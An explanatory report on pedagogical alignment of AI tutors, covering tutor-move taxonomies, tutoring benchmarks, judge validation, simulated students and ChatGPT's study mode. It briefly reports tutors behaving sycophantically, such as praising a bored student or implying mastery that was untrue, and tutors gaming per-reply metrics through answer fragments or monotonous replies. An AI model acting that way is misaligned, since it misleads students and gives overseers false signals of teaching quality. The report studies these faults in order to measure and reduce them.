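# Pedagogical alignment of AI tutors: what prompting and training achieve, and how far they control tutoring behaviour

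## What a tutor does, and what a language model does by default

Pedagogical alignment means shaping a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to guide a student's learning rather than just supply answers. Students already use these models as tutors for homework, programming and revision. Without special instructions, the models mostly explain and solve. A good human tutor also explains and solves, but more often asks what the student has tried, gives a hint, or waits. Developers try to bring the models closer to this mainly by writing instructions for them or training them further. The practical question is how reliably a teacher or developer can control what the tutor does next during a lesson.

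### What human tutors do

Suppose a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. One tutor replies that x is 5 and writes out the derivation. Another suggests putting 2 into the equation. The student gets 11, sees that it should have been 20, and still has the problem to solve. Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) use this equation in *SafeTutors*, a set of test cases for harm in AI tutoring, and count the first reply as the harmful one, although it is correct.

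The suggestion to substitute is a small piece of scaffolding, which is temporary support that lets a student do a step they could not yet do alone. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes from the education literature three properties that separate scaffolding from help in general. The tutor adjusts support to what the learner has just shown (contingency), reduces it over time (fading), and hands responsibility for the task to the learner. The working rule is to give more help after a failure and less after a success, so giving every student the same hint, even a good one, does not count as scaffolding.

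For *MathDial*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) had 91 people with teaching experience tutor a simulated student, a language model playing a sixth-grader who had got a maths word problem wrong. The teachers had to label each message by type before writing it. The most common type, at 37% of messages, pointed the student towards the next useful step ("So what should you do next?"). Others probed the reasoning behind a step. Telling the student the method or the answer was the rarest type, though it became more frequent late in a conversation, when students were stuck on one part of the problem. The teachers reported clearing up the confusion in almost 89% of conversations. They did so mainly with questions in about 75% of all conversations, and by revealing most of the answer in about 14%. A simulated student does not get bored or leave, so teachers in a real classroom might well need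 to tell students more.

### Why holding back can help

One reason for a tutor to withhold an answer is that some difficulties make practice slower and less pleasant but improve what the student remembers later. The psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork call these desirable difficulties. For instance, recalling a fact usually helps a student more than rereading it. A tutor that answers at once removes both the difficulty and its benefit.

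Productive failure, a teaching design developed by Manu Kapur, goes further. Students first attempt a problem without having been taught the method, and most of them fail. The teacher then explains the method and compares it with what they tried. Hou and colleagues stress that the early struggle helps only when this second phase, consolidation, follows. Designers of AI tutors can easily overlook this phase, because it is easier to make a tutor withhold the answer than to make it explain the method at the right time.

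Another worry, specific to AI, is that students get no practice at planning or checking their work if the assistant does both. In one of the studies that Hou and colleagues review, students who practised with an AI assistant did better while they had it and worse once they lost it.

### When to explain instead

Withholding help has drawbacks, and Hou and colleagues list several from earlier work. When 885 students were able to switch off a tutor's restrictions, half of them did. Pupils who had to work with a tutor that only asked questions did the minimum at first and later refused to use it. Confusion helps students learn if they resolve it, but otherwise they become frustrated and then give up. Researchers call the underlying problem the assistance dilemma, in which too little help blocks progress and too much (over-scaffolding) means that the tutor does the thinking.

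No formula settles the dilemma, but direct explanation is clearly better in some cases. A beginner needs more guidance than someone who already knows the area. A student cannot work out a convention or the name of a function by reasoning, so the tutor should simply answer questions about them. A student who is still stuck after several honest attempts should be shown the step they are missing. Hou and colleagues built this last case into a programming tutor. It first points to where the answer lies, then adds a specific hint, then offers a contrasting case. If the student is still stuck after a fixed number of rounds, it gives the answer to that one decision and moves on. As soon as the student uses the help, the tutor returns to the lightest level of help.

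There is less evidence beyond such cases. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, a Google report on building a tutor, looked for a standard of good teaching in learning science and did not find one. They cite a review that extracted thirty instructional principles from only nine sources, and they note that much of the research uses small groups of similar students in narrow settings. Because the right teaching move depends on the student, the subject and the moment, it matters that someone can choose it.

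### How a language model produces a reply

A language model is a mathematical function defined by billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The model's context is all the text it receives before it replies. For the tutor that Jurenka and colleagues built, the context consisted of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the lesson materials, and the conversation so far, in that order.

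From the context the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | context) = P(t₁ | context) × P(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | context, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

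where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the reply. Macina and colleagues use a formula of this form for their tutors, with the maths problem, its solution, the student's attempt and the desired kind of teacher message all inside the context.

"Do not reveal the answer" in a system prompt and "just tell me" from a student are both text that shifts the probabilities of what the model writes next. Training teaches models to give the system prompt more weight, but this is a learned tendency, and nothing in the way the model generates text enforces it as a program enforces a rule. The same context can also lead to different replies on different runs, so one good test conversation proves little. If a reply happens to open with the first line of a solution, the second line becomes very likely.

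The model's memory is also limited, because it carries nothing from one turn to the next except what is in the context, which has a maximum length. When a lesson exceeded that length, Jurenka and colleagues' software kept all the instructions in the system prompt but dropped the oldest messages, so the model no longer had a record of how the student started.

Prompting changes a language model's behaviour by changing its context, and training does so by changing its weights. A newer approach alters the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a reply, leaving the context and weights unchanged.

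### Why the default is to answer

Pre-training, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights until it predicts text from the internet well. Jurenka and colleagues point out that this text contains very little high-quality teaching. Later stages turn the model into an assistant. It first learns to imitate good example replies. People then compare pairs of replies, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

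According to Jurenka and colleagues, as of 2024 the raters in this kind of training judged single replies, not whole conversations. A rater who sees one question and two candidate replies has good reason to prefer the one that answers the question. Any benefit from a hint would appear two or three turns later, which the rating doesn't cover.

They trace several familiar faults to this. Assistants give the answer early, seldom ask follow-up questions, and write long replies that include everything relevant. They are also prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A sycophantic tutor is slow to point out mistakes, and a student can talk it out of teaching. The report warned that models were improving fast and that some of these findings might not last.

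The best-known early measurement comes from MathDial. When Macina and colleagues asked the ChatGPT of 2023 to tutor a student as a teacher would, it revealed the solution 66% of the time and gave incorrect feedback 59% of the time. The 66% appears to be a share of single replies, since it comes from an evaluation in which three experts each rated 50 replies. The experts agreed only loosely on how much room a reply left the student. In whole conversations with a simulated student, ChatGPT told the final answer before the student had found it in 16% of cases within five turns and 32% within ten, compared with 4% within ten turns in the human teachers' conversations. The gap between model and teacher was large on either measure, but reading the 66% as a share of conversations would overstate it.

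A later model responded to real students in much the same way. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified 14,637 replies that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to 203 students on a university AI course in 2024 and 2025. The model's only instruction was to be a helpful assistant.

| What the reply does | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Solves the task | 55.2% |
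| Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| Hints at a concept or the place of an error | 0.3% |
| Asks the student to reason or try | 2.0% |
| Gives no substantive help | 2.2% |

A language model classified the responses and matched human labels about 75% of the time. Its most common error was labelling a full solution as an explanation, so the true share of solutions is probably higher. These students were often asking for code, and the model answering them had no instructions to teach. The results are a baseline for tutoring prompts and training to improve on, and Lee and colleagues do not call them evidence of harm.

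Tutoring instructions and stronger models do not remove the weakness. *SIT-Eval* (Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, against twelve rules of good tutoring. A simulated student did things such as plead for the answer or wander off topic, and a second model judged each reply. All eight models had most trouble with Socratic questioning, which includes not solving the problem for the student, and with asking what an unclear message meant. The judge was right only 77% of the time on the rule against revealing information, and across all the rules it tended to be too strict, so its errors may account for some of the apparent weakness.

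### What "pedagogical alignment" has come to mean

In *Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models*, Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "pedagogical alignment" for the objective of training a model to break problems into steps and offer hints. AI developers commonly aim for models that are helpful, honest and harmless, and Sonkar and colleagues argued that "helpful" changes its meaning in education, where a helpful tutor guides students in this way. They pursued this objective by training on preferences between replies.

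Others have since extended the idea in two ways. In *Towards the Pedagogical Steering of Large Language Models for Tutoring*, Puech, Macina and colleagues (2025) used prompts, without retraining, to try to get a model to follow a teaching plan over many turns. The plan they chose was productive failure. *LearnLM* (2024), a later report from Google's programme, drops the fixed target because ideal tutoring varies too much across ages, subjects, cultures and products to define once. It aims instead for a model that follows whatever teaching instructions the developer writes.

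The two definitions can conflict. A model that always prefers hints does well by Sonkar and colleagues' definition, but badly by the *LearnLM* one if the teacher has asked for a direct explanation.

### Four tests of control

Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *PIVOT* that prompts are easy to change but fragile, while training gives steadier behaviour but leaves the teacher no explicit way to choose the next move. They say existing methods lack inference-time control, the ability to choose and change the tutor's behaviour while it is in use, without retraining it. This claim needs testing, since a developer can rewrite a prompt in the middle of a lesson. Four questions make the idea concrete enough to test.

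1. Selection: can a teacher ask for a particular tutor move, such as a hint or a question about the student's reasoning, and get it?
2. Amount: can the teacher set how much help the tutor gives?
3. Switching: can the teacher change these settings during the lesson, and does the next reply follow the change?
4. Reliability under pushback: does the setting hold when the student resists it?

A tutor move is the teaching function of a single reply, and Fawzi and colleagues distinguish seven. The choice of move partly determines how much help the student gets, since a hint gives less away than an explanation. But hints also differ in how much they give away: one may name a concept, while another leaves the student only a single number to fill in. Scaffolding by definition also requires switching, because a tutor that always responds the same way cannot give more help after a failure and less after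 a success.

Demanding the answer is only one form of pushback. The scheme in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) also covers ignoring the guidance, rewording the request to get round it, showing impatience, and giving a token response before asking for the answer again. Such behaviour is common. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared 9,490 tutoring chats from nine collections and found that students in real deployments took up the tutor's guidance much less than is assumed in the standard test sets. In one chat from a university platform, the tutor kept scaffolding until the student explicitly demanded the answer, and then gave it.

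Neagu and colleagues add that bypassing the guidance is not always bad for the student, who may have a good goal that the tutor's designers did not foresee. A tutor is therefore reliable under pushback if it gives the answer when the teacher has set it to, and not before. For example, a tutor told to reveal a step after three failed attempts should reveal it then, but not at the student's first complaint.

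## Describing the tutoring you want and measuring it

Before running these tests, a developer has to replace "teach well" with descriptions precise enough that two people reading the same conversation would score it the same way. The tutor move is a good unit for this because a reader can usually identify the kind of move from the tutor's reply. Fawzi and colleagues drew their seven moves from older tutoring software and research on classroom talk, and a single line of algebra can illustrate all seven.

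### Seven replies to one mistake

A student solving 3x + 5 = 17 adds 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and writes 3x = 22. The correct line is 3x = 12, which gives x = 4.

| Move | What the tutor does | Possible reply | What the reply gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Judges the student's answer and stops | "Not quite." | That the line is wrong |
| Pump | Invites the student to say more, without narrowing the possibilities | "Can you talk me through how you're solving this?" | Nothing, not even that there is a mistake |
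| Focusing | Asks the student to explain something they did | "How did you get the 22?" | Where to look |
| Hint | Adds a clue but leaves real work | "The left side has 5 added to it. What would undo that?" | The idea behind the step; the student still has to subtract and then divide |
| Prompt | Nearly completes the step, leaving a word or a number | "Take 5 from both sides, so 3x = 17 − 5, which is…?" | The whole step except one subtraction |
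| Assertion | States the answer, correction or explanation | "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 12, so x = 4." | Everything |
| Metacognition | Asks how the student feels about their understanding | "How confident are you about rearranging equations?" | Nothing about this problem |

In this list, a "prompt" is a kind of tutor reply, not the prompt a developer writes for the model. Fawzi and colleagues class feedback, pump and focusing as scaffolding, and hint, prompt and assertion as moves that reveal progressively more of the answer. They use "scaffolding" more narrowly than usual, since most teachers would also count a hint.

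Feedback and assertions, like hints, vary in how much they give away. A student who added the 5 can work out from "Not quite" that they should probably have subtracted it, since those are the only two likely moves. On a longer problem, the same words would hardly help. An assertion can give the full solution or just one step, such as "that should be 3x = 12", which leaves the division to the student.

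### Where one move ends and the next begins

Real replies are harder to label than the ones in the table, so Fawzi and colleagues wrote rules for the borderline cases. Their model judge is a language model that labels each reply against a written rubric. Before labelling a reply, it has to read the whole conversation and decide whether the reply adds anything new. "Yes, subtract 5 from both sides" is an assertion if the student had not thought of subtracting, but feedback if the student has just suggested it.

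When a reply combines moves, a substantive question at the end usually decides the label, so "Not quite. What would undo adding 5?" counts as a hint. A reply that gives the whole answer and then asks "Does that make sense?" is still an assertion. "What else do you notice?" is a pump, whereas "What information in the problem haven't you used yet?" is normally a hint, because it directs the student to look for something specific. An eighth label, generic, covers small talk and other non-teaching replies.

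The rules make counting possible but lose some detail. With one label per reply, a hint that includes "not quite" is recorded only as a hint, and a teacher may care about both parts.

### Four measures on five conversations

Suppose a developer tests a tutor on five problems with a simulated student. In each conversation, the developer requests one tutoring move, and the tutor is supposed to not reveal the final answer. The simulated student attempts each problem ten times before the conversation and ten times after it. A scoring model also rates the tutor's reply and a human teacher's reply at the same point in the conversation. All numbers here are invented.

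| Conversation | Move requested | Move judged | Answer leaked | Correct before | Correct after | Tutor's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hint | Hint | No | 2 | 7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| B | Hint | Prompt | No | 4 | 8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| C | Focusing | Focusing | No | 3 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| D | Pump | Pump | No | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| E | Focusing | Assertion | Yes | 2 | 10 | −1.5 | 1.7 |

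**Hit rate** is the share of replies that make the requested move, according to the judge. Here it is 3 out of 5, or 60%. It suits the selection test, and also the switching test if the developer computes it on the first reply after a change of setting. It needs a baseline, because if a tutor gives hints in 40% of its replies anyway, a hit rate of 50% for hints shows little control. A hit can also be bad teaching. Fawzi and colleagues have separate judges for relevance and fluency but none for mathematical correctness, so "the answer is x = 9" would pass as a relevant, fluent and successful assertion.

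**Leakage rate** is the share of conversations in which the tutor reveals a solution it was meant to withhold. Here that is 1 out of 5, or 20%. If each conversation has four tutor replies, the same leak is 5% of replies. A developer also has to decide whether revealing an intermediate line such as 3x = 12 counts as a leak.

**Change in solve rate** is the share of correct attempts after the conversation minus the share before it:

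30/50 − 12/50 = 60% − 24% = 36 percentage points

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) use this measure to train and test a tutor. They kept only problems that their simulated student solved between 1% and 60% of the time, which leaves room for improvement. The simulated student's weights never change, so it "learns" only in the sense that it does better with the conversation in its context. If the conversation contains the answer, the student can copy it. In the invented data, conversation E, where the tutor gives away the answer, accounts for 8 of the 18 extra correct attempts, so the tutor's worst reply appears to be its most effective.

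**Win rate** is the share of cases in which the scoring model rates the tutor's reply above the teacher's. The tutor wins in every case except E, so its win rate is 80%. Its wins include D, where the student made no progress.

Five conversations are far too few. Even with 100, a measured leakage rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so a developer could not distinguish it from 25%. None of the four measures directly shows how much help the tutor gave, which is the second of the four tests of control.

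### MRBench and its eight questions

The first three measures are mostly matters of counting. Win rate depends on someone having decided what good tutoring looks like. For mistakes in maths, the most widely used attempt is MRBench, a test set by Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*. It consists of 192 conversations that break off after a student's mistake or confusion, with 1,596 replies from human tutors and seven language models. Human annotators labelled every reply on eight dimensions:

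- Mistake identification: does the reply recognise that there is a mistake?
- Mistake location: does it point to where the mistake is?
- Revealing the answer: does it give the answer away? (The desired label is no.)
- Guidance: does it offer relevant help, such as a hint or an explanation?
- Actionability: is it clear what the student should do next?
- Coherence: does it follow from what the student said?
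- Tone: is it encouraging?
- Human-likeness: does it sound like a person?

The list of moves classifies a tutor's reply by type, while the MRBench rubric is meant to measure its quality. "How did you get the 22?" is a focusing move even if it wasn't a sensible question to ask. The rubric is based on the assumption that a good reply never reveals the answer, which is wrong for a student who has already failed several times.

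The eight labels also provide less information than their number suggests. In *Psychometric Analysis of MRBench V2*, Sharma (2026) applied the methods psychologists use to check questionnaires to a later version of the benchmark with 200 conversations. Six of the eight dimensions rise and fall together closely enough to form a single scale, and the other two do not work as intended. Sharma also found that the scale does not work the same way for models of different sizes, so comparing a small model with a large one is risky. It is not yet known whether a high score predicts anything outside the benchmark.

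The original results for particular models are out of date. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) reports that models come close to expert tutors on a composite of quality ratings, though their wording and teaching habits differ. Its scoring method is worth copying. It scores each reply by how far it is above or below the average for all replies to the same student message, so a tutor given easy messages gains no advantage.

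### MathTutorBench and the learned score

Human labelling is slow, and developers have to repeat it for every new model, so Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model in *MathTutorBench*. This small language model reads a conversation and a reply, then gives the reply a numerical score for teaching quality.

They built its training data out of pairs. For replies from MRBench, they counted how many of the desired labels each one had and treated the reply with more as the better of the two. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes this count as a plain sum over the eight dimensions, so an encouraging tone earns as much as useful guidance. They took further pairs from the MathDial conversations, using the teachers' own labels. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

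loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse) − m)

where r is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin m can be zero, or it can be the difference between the two counts, which demands a bigger gap in score where the gap in quality is bigger. With m = 0, the loss is 0.31 if the better reply scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Repeated over about 8,000 pairs, this teaches the model to rank replies. The scores have no natural unit, which is why the benchmark reports wins.

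Macina and colleagues tested the reward model on 482 replies by novice tutors, each paired with an expert's rewrite. It scored the expert's version higher 84% of the time. General-purpose language models given only a written description of good teaching stayed below 70%, and reward models built for ordinary chat did little better than chance. The 84% is a good result, but the test may be easier than it sounds, because novices in this collection tend to give the answer while experts tend to ask or hint. A model that had only learned to score questions higher would also do well.

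The rest of the benchmark covers maths and diagnosis. A model has to solve problems, break a solution into guiding questions, judge whether a student's solution is right, find the first wrong step, and reach the correct answer despite a student's mistake. It then writes tutor replies, once with a short instruction and once with a detailed list of good teaching behaviours. The reward model compares these replies with a teacher's.

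The results confirm that solving and tutoring are different skills. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, solved 88% of the problems but won only 6% of the comparisons with teachers. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, won 64%, although it solved 60% of the problems and got past a student's mistake to the right answer only 13% of the time. It probably doesn't tutor better than the teachers did, and the reward model probably responds more to the form of good tutoring, mainly questions and short nudges, than to whether the content makes sense. Win rates also depend on the instructions a model is given. GPT-4o won 50% of comparisons with the short instruction and 82% with the detailed one.

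### KMP-Bench and requested principles

This reward model would tend to score a tutor poorly for explaining something well, even if a teacher had asked for an explanation, because it learned from pairs in which giving away the solution counts against a reply. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents KMP-Bench, which covers maths up to about age 14 and handles such cases better. Its main part cuts tutoring dialogues off just before a tutor's turn and tells the model under test which of six teaching principles the next reply should follow: challenge, explanation, modelling, practice, questioning or feedback. This is close to the selection test, but with broader categories than the seven moves.

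A model judge then compares the new reply with the one in the original dialogue and records a win, tie or loss on each criterion. There are 22 criteria, four that apply to every reply and three for each principle. Ties do not count as wins, so a tutor as good as the original could score well below 50%. A second part of the benchmark tests component skills: answering a series of harder follow-up questions, finding and correcting errors, and writing new practice problems.

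Language models wrote the roughly 4,600 dialogues used as the standard of comparison, working from human-checked outlines. Gemini 2.0 Flash generated most of the teaching material behind the dialogues, judged the replies and was one of the models tested. Models used as judges sometimes favour their own output, but there is no obvious sign of that here. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an overall win rate of 41%, against 73% for both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

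### Checking the judge

Almost every number so far depends on a model judge, which researchers usually validate by having people label a sample of the same replies. The simplest measure is how often the judge and the people agree, but this can mislead. If a person marks 10 of 100 replies as leaks, a judge that never reports a leak agrees with the person 90% of the time but misses all 10 leaks.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

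κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned labels at random, each in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the judge that never reports a leak, pₑ = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = 0. A better judge might catch 8 of the 10 leaks and raise 4 false alarms. Its agreement is 94%, its chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.804, and its kappa is 0.69.

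Fawzi and colleagues had two people independently label 160 tutor replies from three collections covering school maths, earth science and a university AI course. The annotators agreed with each other at κ = 0.929, and the model judge agreed with the human labels at 0.954. The paper's text reports agreement between the annotators above 0.88 for every move, but its breakdown gives 0.846 for focusing, which is easy to confuse with a pump or a hint. The judge agreed least with the human labels on hints, at 0.890.

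These figures are very high for labelling dialogue, but the 160 replies are split among eight labels, an average of 20 each, so a perfect score on one move is based on few examples. The annotators also discussed their disagreements and used them to sharpen the rubric. If they then scored the judge on the same replies, the result will be somewhat too high. A developer who adopts this judge for another subject should check it against a newly labelled sample.

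Agreement is much lower on whether a reply was good. Maurya and colleagues' human annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 on MRBench, but the scores from the two model judges they tried had a weak or even negative correlation with the human scores on most dimensions. Purpose-built graders did better in a 2025 competition on four of the dimensions, but *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that the best results were only about 0.58 to 0.72 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common labels equally.

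Newer judges with detailed rubrics look better, although the published figures are hard to compare. In *MMTutorBench* (2025), a test of maths tutoring that includes images, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.725 with experts' scores. Correlation ignores constant bias, so a judge that scored every reply one point too high could still have a correlation of 1. Shi and colleagues report 89.8% agreement with human experts on 300 replies, without correcting for chance. The humans judged that the tutors in that sample won about 70% of the criteria, so a judge that always answered "win" would have agreed with them about 70% of the time.

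Given careful rules, a current model can judge about as well as a person whether a reply was a hint. Judging whether a hint was the right thing to offer at that moment is harder, and people disagree about it too.

### High scores for poor tutoring

A tutor that answers every message with "Interesting, what else?" has a leakage rate of zero and, if the teacher asks for pumps, a perfect hit rate.

Human tutors can fail in a similar way. The novice tutors in MRBench avoided giving away the answer in 80% of their replies, but only 1.67% of their replies made clear what the student should do next. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that LearnLM 2.0, Google's tutoring model, leaked the solution in under 1% of conversations but raised the simulated student's solve rate by only about 4 points. When Shi and colleagues sorted the errors that leading models made on KMP-Bench, 23% were vague questions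 that evaded the task and another 26% substituted something else for what the student needed.

Leakage and change in solve rate are best reported together, because a silent tutor won't raise the solve rate and a tutor that tells students the answer will score badly on leakage. A tutor can still do well on both measures without teaching much. It could ask "what is 17 − 5?" and then "what is 12 ÷ 3?", and the student would reach x = 4 without being told the answer or thinking about equations. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw some of their models use answer fragments like these as a shortcut. The share of prompt moves in a conversation would reveal this kind of over-scaffolding, so it is worth looking at the whole distribution of moves as well as the hit rate.

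Scores for single replies also miss how a conversation develops. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a tutor optimised for a teaching metric that rated moves one at a time. Its most damaging fault was monotony, which ratings of individual moves cannot detect. In one part of the test, a corrected version of the model chose the same option for every learner, and its total score went up. The paper recommends scoring variation, progression and fading separately, and measuring adaptation as the difference between the tutor's replies to different learners. For the equation, that would mean giving the tutor two conversations that are identical except that one student has just made a first slip and the other has failed three times. If the tutor gives both students the same reply, it is not adapting.

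### Do simulated students behave like students?

Change in solve rate and most leakage tests rely on a simulated student. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues tested how realistic such students are in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026). They used about 1,900 online chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils working on maths questions. For chats held back from training, they had a model write each student message from the conversation up to that point, then compared each one with what the pupil had written.

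Simple instructions worked badly for making GPT-4.1 imitate a real pupil. With a prompt adapted from the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their simulated student, the model made the same kind of contribution as the pupil, such as answering or asking for information, only half the time. Where the pupil had made an error, the model reproduced it in 2% of cases. Adding a summary of how that pupil behaved in the conversation raised the error reproduction rate to 19%, which is still low given that the summary described the behaviour the model was meant to imitate.

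The simulated students were also unrealistically good. They answered correctly and asked for information more often than real pupils, and they rarely just acknowledged a message or drifted off topic. Even with an example dialogue to imitate, GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven words per message, in complete, punctuated sentences, while the real pupils wrote about four.

Fine-tuning small models on real chats helped. The best of them made the same kind of contribution as the real pupil in 68% of messages and sounded much more like pupils, though at two words per message they were now too brief. They still reproduced the pupil's error only 5% to 8% of the time. Every method also produced much the same student each time, whereas some real pupils are talkative, some are terse and some seem helpless throughout.

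Nobody knows how high these scores could go, because even a real pupil would not write the same message twice. The study covers one subject on one platform, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues ran their simulated student on a different model, so the numbers do not transfer exactly. Even so, tests with simulated students probably overstate how well light guidance works, because a simulated student that is cooperative and usually right will respond productively to a vague question that would leave a real 12-year-old stuck. They are also likely to understate how often students push back, unless the developer writes resistance into the simulation.

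## Writing instructions for the tutor

The easiest way to make a tutor ask questions and give hints is to tell it to in a system prompt that stays the same for every conversation. Jurenka and colleagues report that 25 of the 33 papers at a 2023 workshop on generative AI in education used some form of prompting. Prompting needs no training data, and it works on models whose weights the developer cannot change. Teachers can also read the instructions and rewrite any line they disagree with, which they cannot do with a model's weights.

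### A prompt for one equation

A tutoring prompt usually sets out a role, a rule about answers, an order of steps and a way of adapting to the student. Many also include an example. Jurenka and colleagues' illustrative prompt mostly sets the order of steps: the tutor introduces itself, asks what the student would like to learn, and waits for the response before going on. The short prompt below is for the student who turned 3x + 5 = 17 into 3x = 22.

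| Part | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Role and goal | You are tutoring a 12-year-old who is learning to solve equations such as 3x + 5 = 17. The goal is that the student can solve the next one alone. |
| Rule on answers | Do not give the value of x or write out a step the student has not tried, unless the rules below tell you to. |
| Order of steps | If a line is wrong, first ask how the student got it. If that does not help, give one hint about which operation to undo. After three failed attempts at the same step, show that step, explain why it works, and let the student do the next one. |
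| Adaptation | Give less help after each success. If the student solves an equation without help, offer a harder one, such as 5x − 4 = 2x + 11. |
| Pace | Ask one question per message, then wait. Answer questions about notation directly. |
| Example | The student writes 3x = 22. A good reply is "How did you get the 22?" A bad reply is "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 12." |

The instructions state the goal first because a model tends to treat a correct answer as sufficient unless told otherwise. Banning the tutor from giving answers could leave a student stuck, so the instructions also include the three-attempt rule.

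Even this short prompt leaves a lot to the model's judgement. It doesn't specify whether "idk" counts as a failed attempt, or whether writing 3x = 22 and then 3x = 21 is one mistake or two. The model also has to work out the number of attempts from the conversation every time it replies, unless a separate program keeps count and rewrites the prompt before each reply. The model may also copy the example and respond to every mistake with "How did you get that?"

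A teacher who wants more help for the class can change "three" to "one", and a teacher who wants only questions can delete the hint. So a prompt gives teachers some control over which tutoring moves the tutor makes and how much help it gives. Changing these during the lesson is harder, because either the model must apply a rule such as "give less help after each success" by itself, or someone must edit the prompt while the student is working.

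### ChatGPT's study mode

The best-known tutor of this kind is probably ChatGPT's study mode. OpenAI announced it in *Introducing study mode* (29 July 2025) as a setting that users could turn on and off during a conversation. It used a system prompt that OpenAI had written with teachers, scientists and specialists in pedagogy. The prompt was meant to encourage active participation and reflection, keep the amount of information manageable, foster curiosity and give useful feedback.

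OpenAI acknowledged that using instructions let it learn from students and revise quickly, but led to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations. It planned to train the tutoring behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked best.

The instructions had some effect. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* describes a test by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families. The testers asked for a paragraph about *To Kill a Mockingbird* with a few typos, to sound like a ninth-grader's. Standard ChatGPT wrote it, while study mode declined and offered to work on the paragraph with the student.

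The effect of the instructions also depended on the underlying model. In *First Impressions of ChatGPT's Study Mode*, written at launch, Leon Furze tried an advanced school maths problem on two models with study mode on. The model o3, which was for paying subscribers and reasons at length before replying, gave a short reply prompting the user to recall related topics. GPT-4o, the default model and the one free users got, solved the problem step by step, much as it did with study mode off.

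In this case, the students who paid nothing got the weaker tutor, but this is one problem, and another run might have gone differently. Still, there is no reason to expect two models to respond in the same way to the same instructions, so a developer who has tested a prompt on one model needs to test it again on the next.

Furze also found a simpler fault. When asked for help with the word "synecdoche", study mode gave several questions at once and then a quiz, with no chance to reply in between. When Furze played a bored student and asked what the point was, study mode responded by praising the question as the sort that strong literature students ask.

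Seven months later, Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reported similarly mixed results. The reviewer, who teaches college writing, deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. Study mode caught the mistake and explained how to get the correct exponent, −5. It did well on specific questions like this. On calculus it produced about two pages of dense text, and in a few sessions it implied that the reviewer had mastered material when this was plainly untrue. Asking it to slow down helped, though a struggling student may not know to ask.

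Study mode did worst on the essay test. It first refused to write the paper, then offered a list of common arguments to choose from and a thesis sentence with three blanks to fill in. When the reviewer submitted an opening paragraph, it gave a fair critique and then a rewritten version as an "example". Under the seven tutor moves, the thesis with blanks is a prompt and the rewritten paragraph is an assertion. The instruction not to write the essay perhaps failed to prevent these steps because each one looks like something a helpful tutor might do.

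### Study mode since the launch

Most of what OpenAI has announced since then concerns who can turn study mode on. For a while it was hard to find. In May 2026 the academic Ethan Mollick noticed that it seemed to have disappeared. OpenAI replied that it still worked through typed commands, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Study Mode remains live via shortcuts*. In July OpenAI let parents make it the default for a teenager's new chats.

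The following month, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for users the company believes are under 18. This version replaced the parents' setting with "study hours", scheduled times when new chats start in study mode. It also added a reminder that points teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework. The announcement does not mention training the tutoring behaviour into the models, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has carried out its 2025 plan.

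OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, says study mode now works with every ChatGPT model. It also warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer. It suggests that the student ask for hints instead, which leaves part of the control with the person most tempted to give it up.

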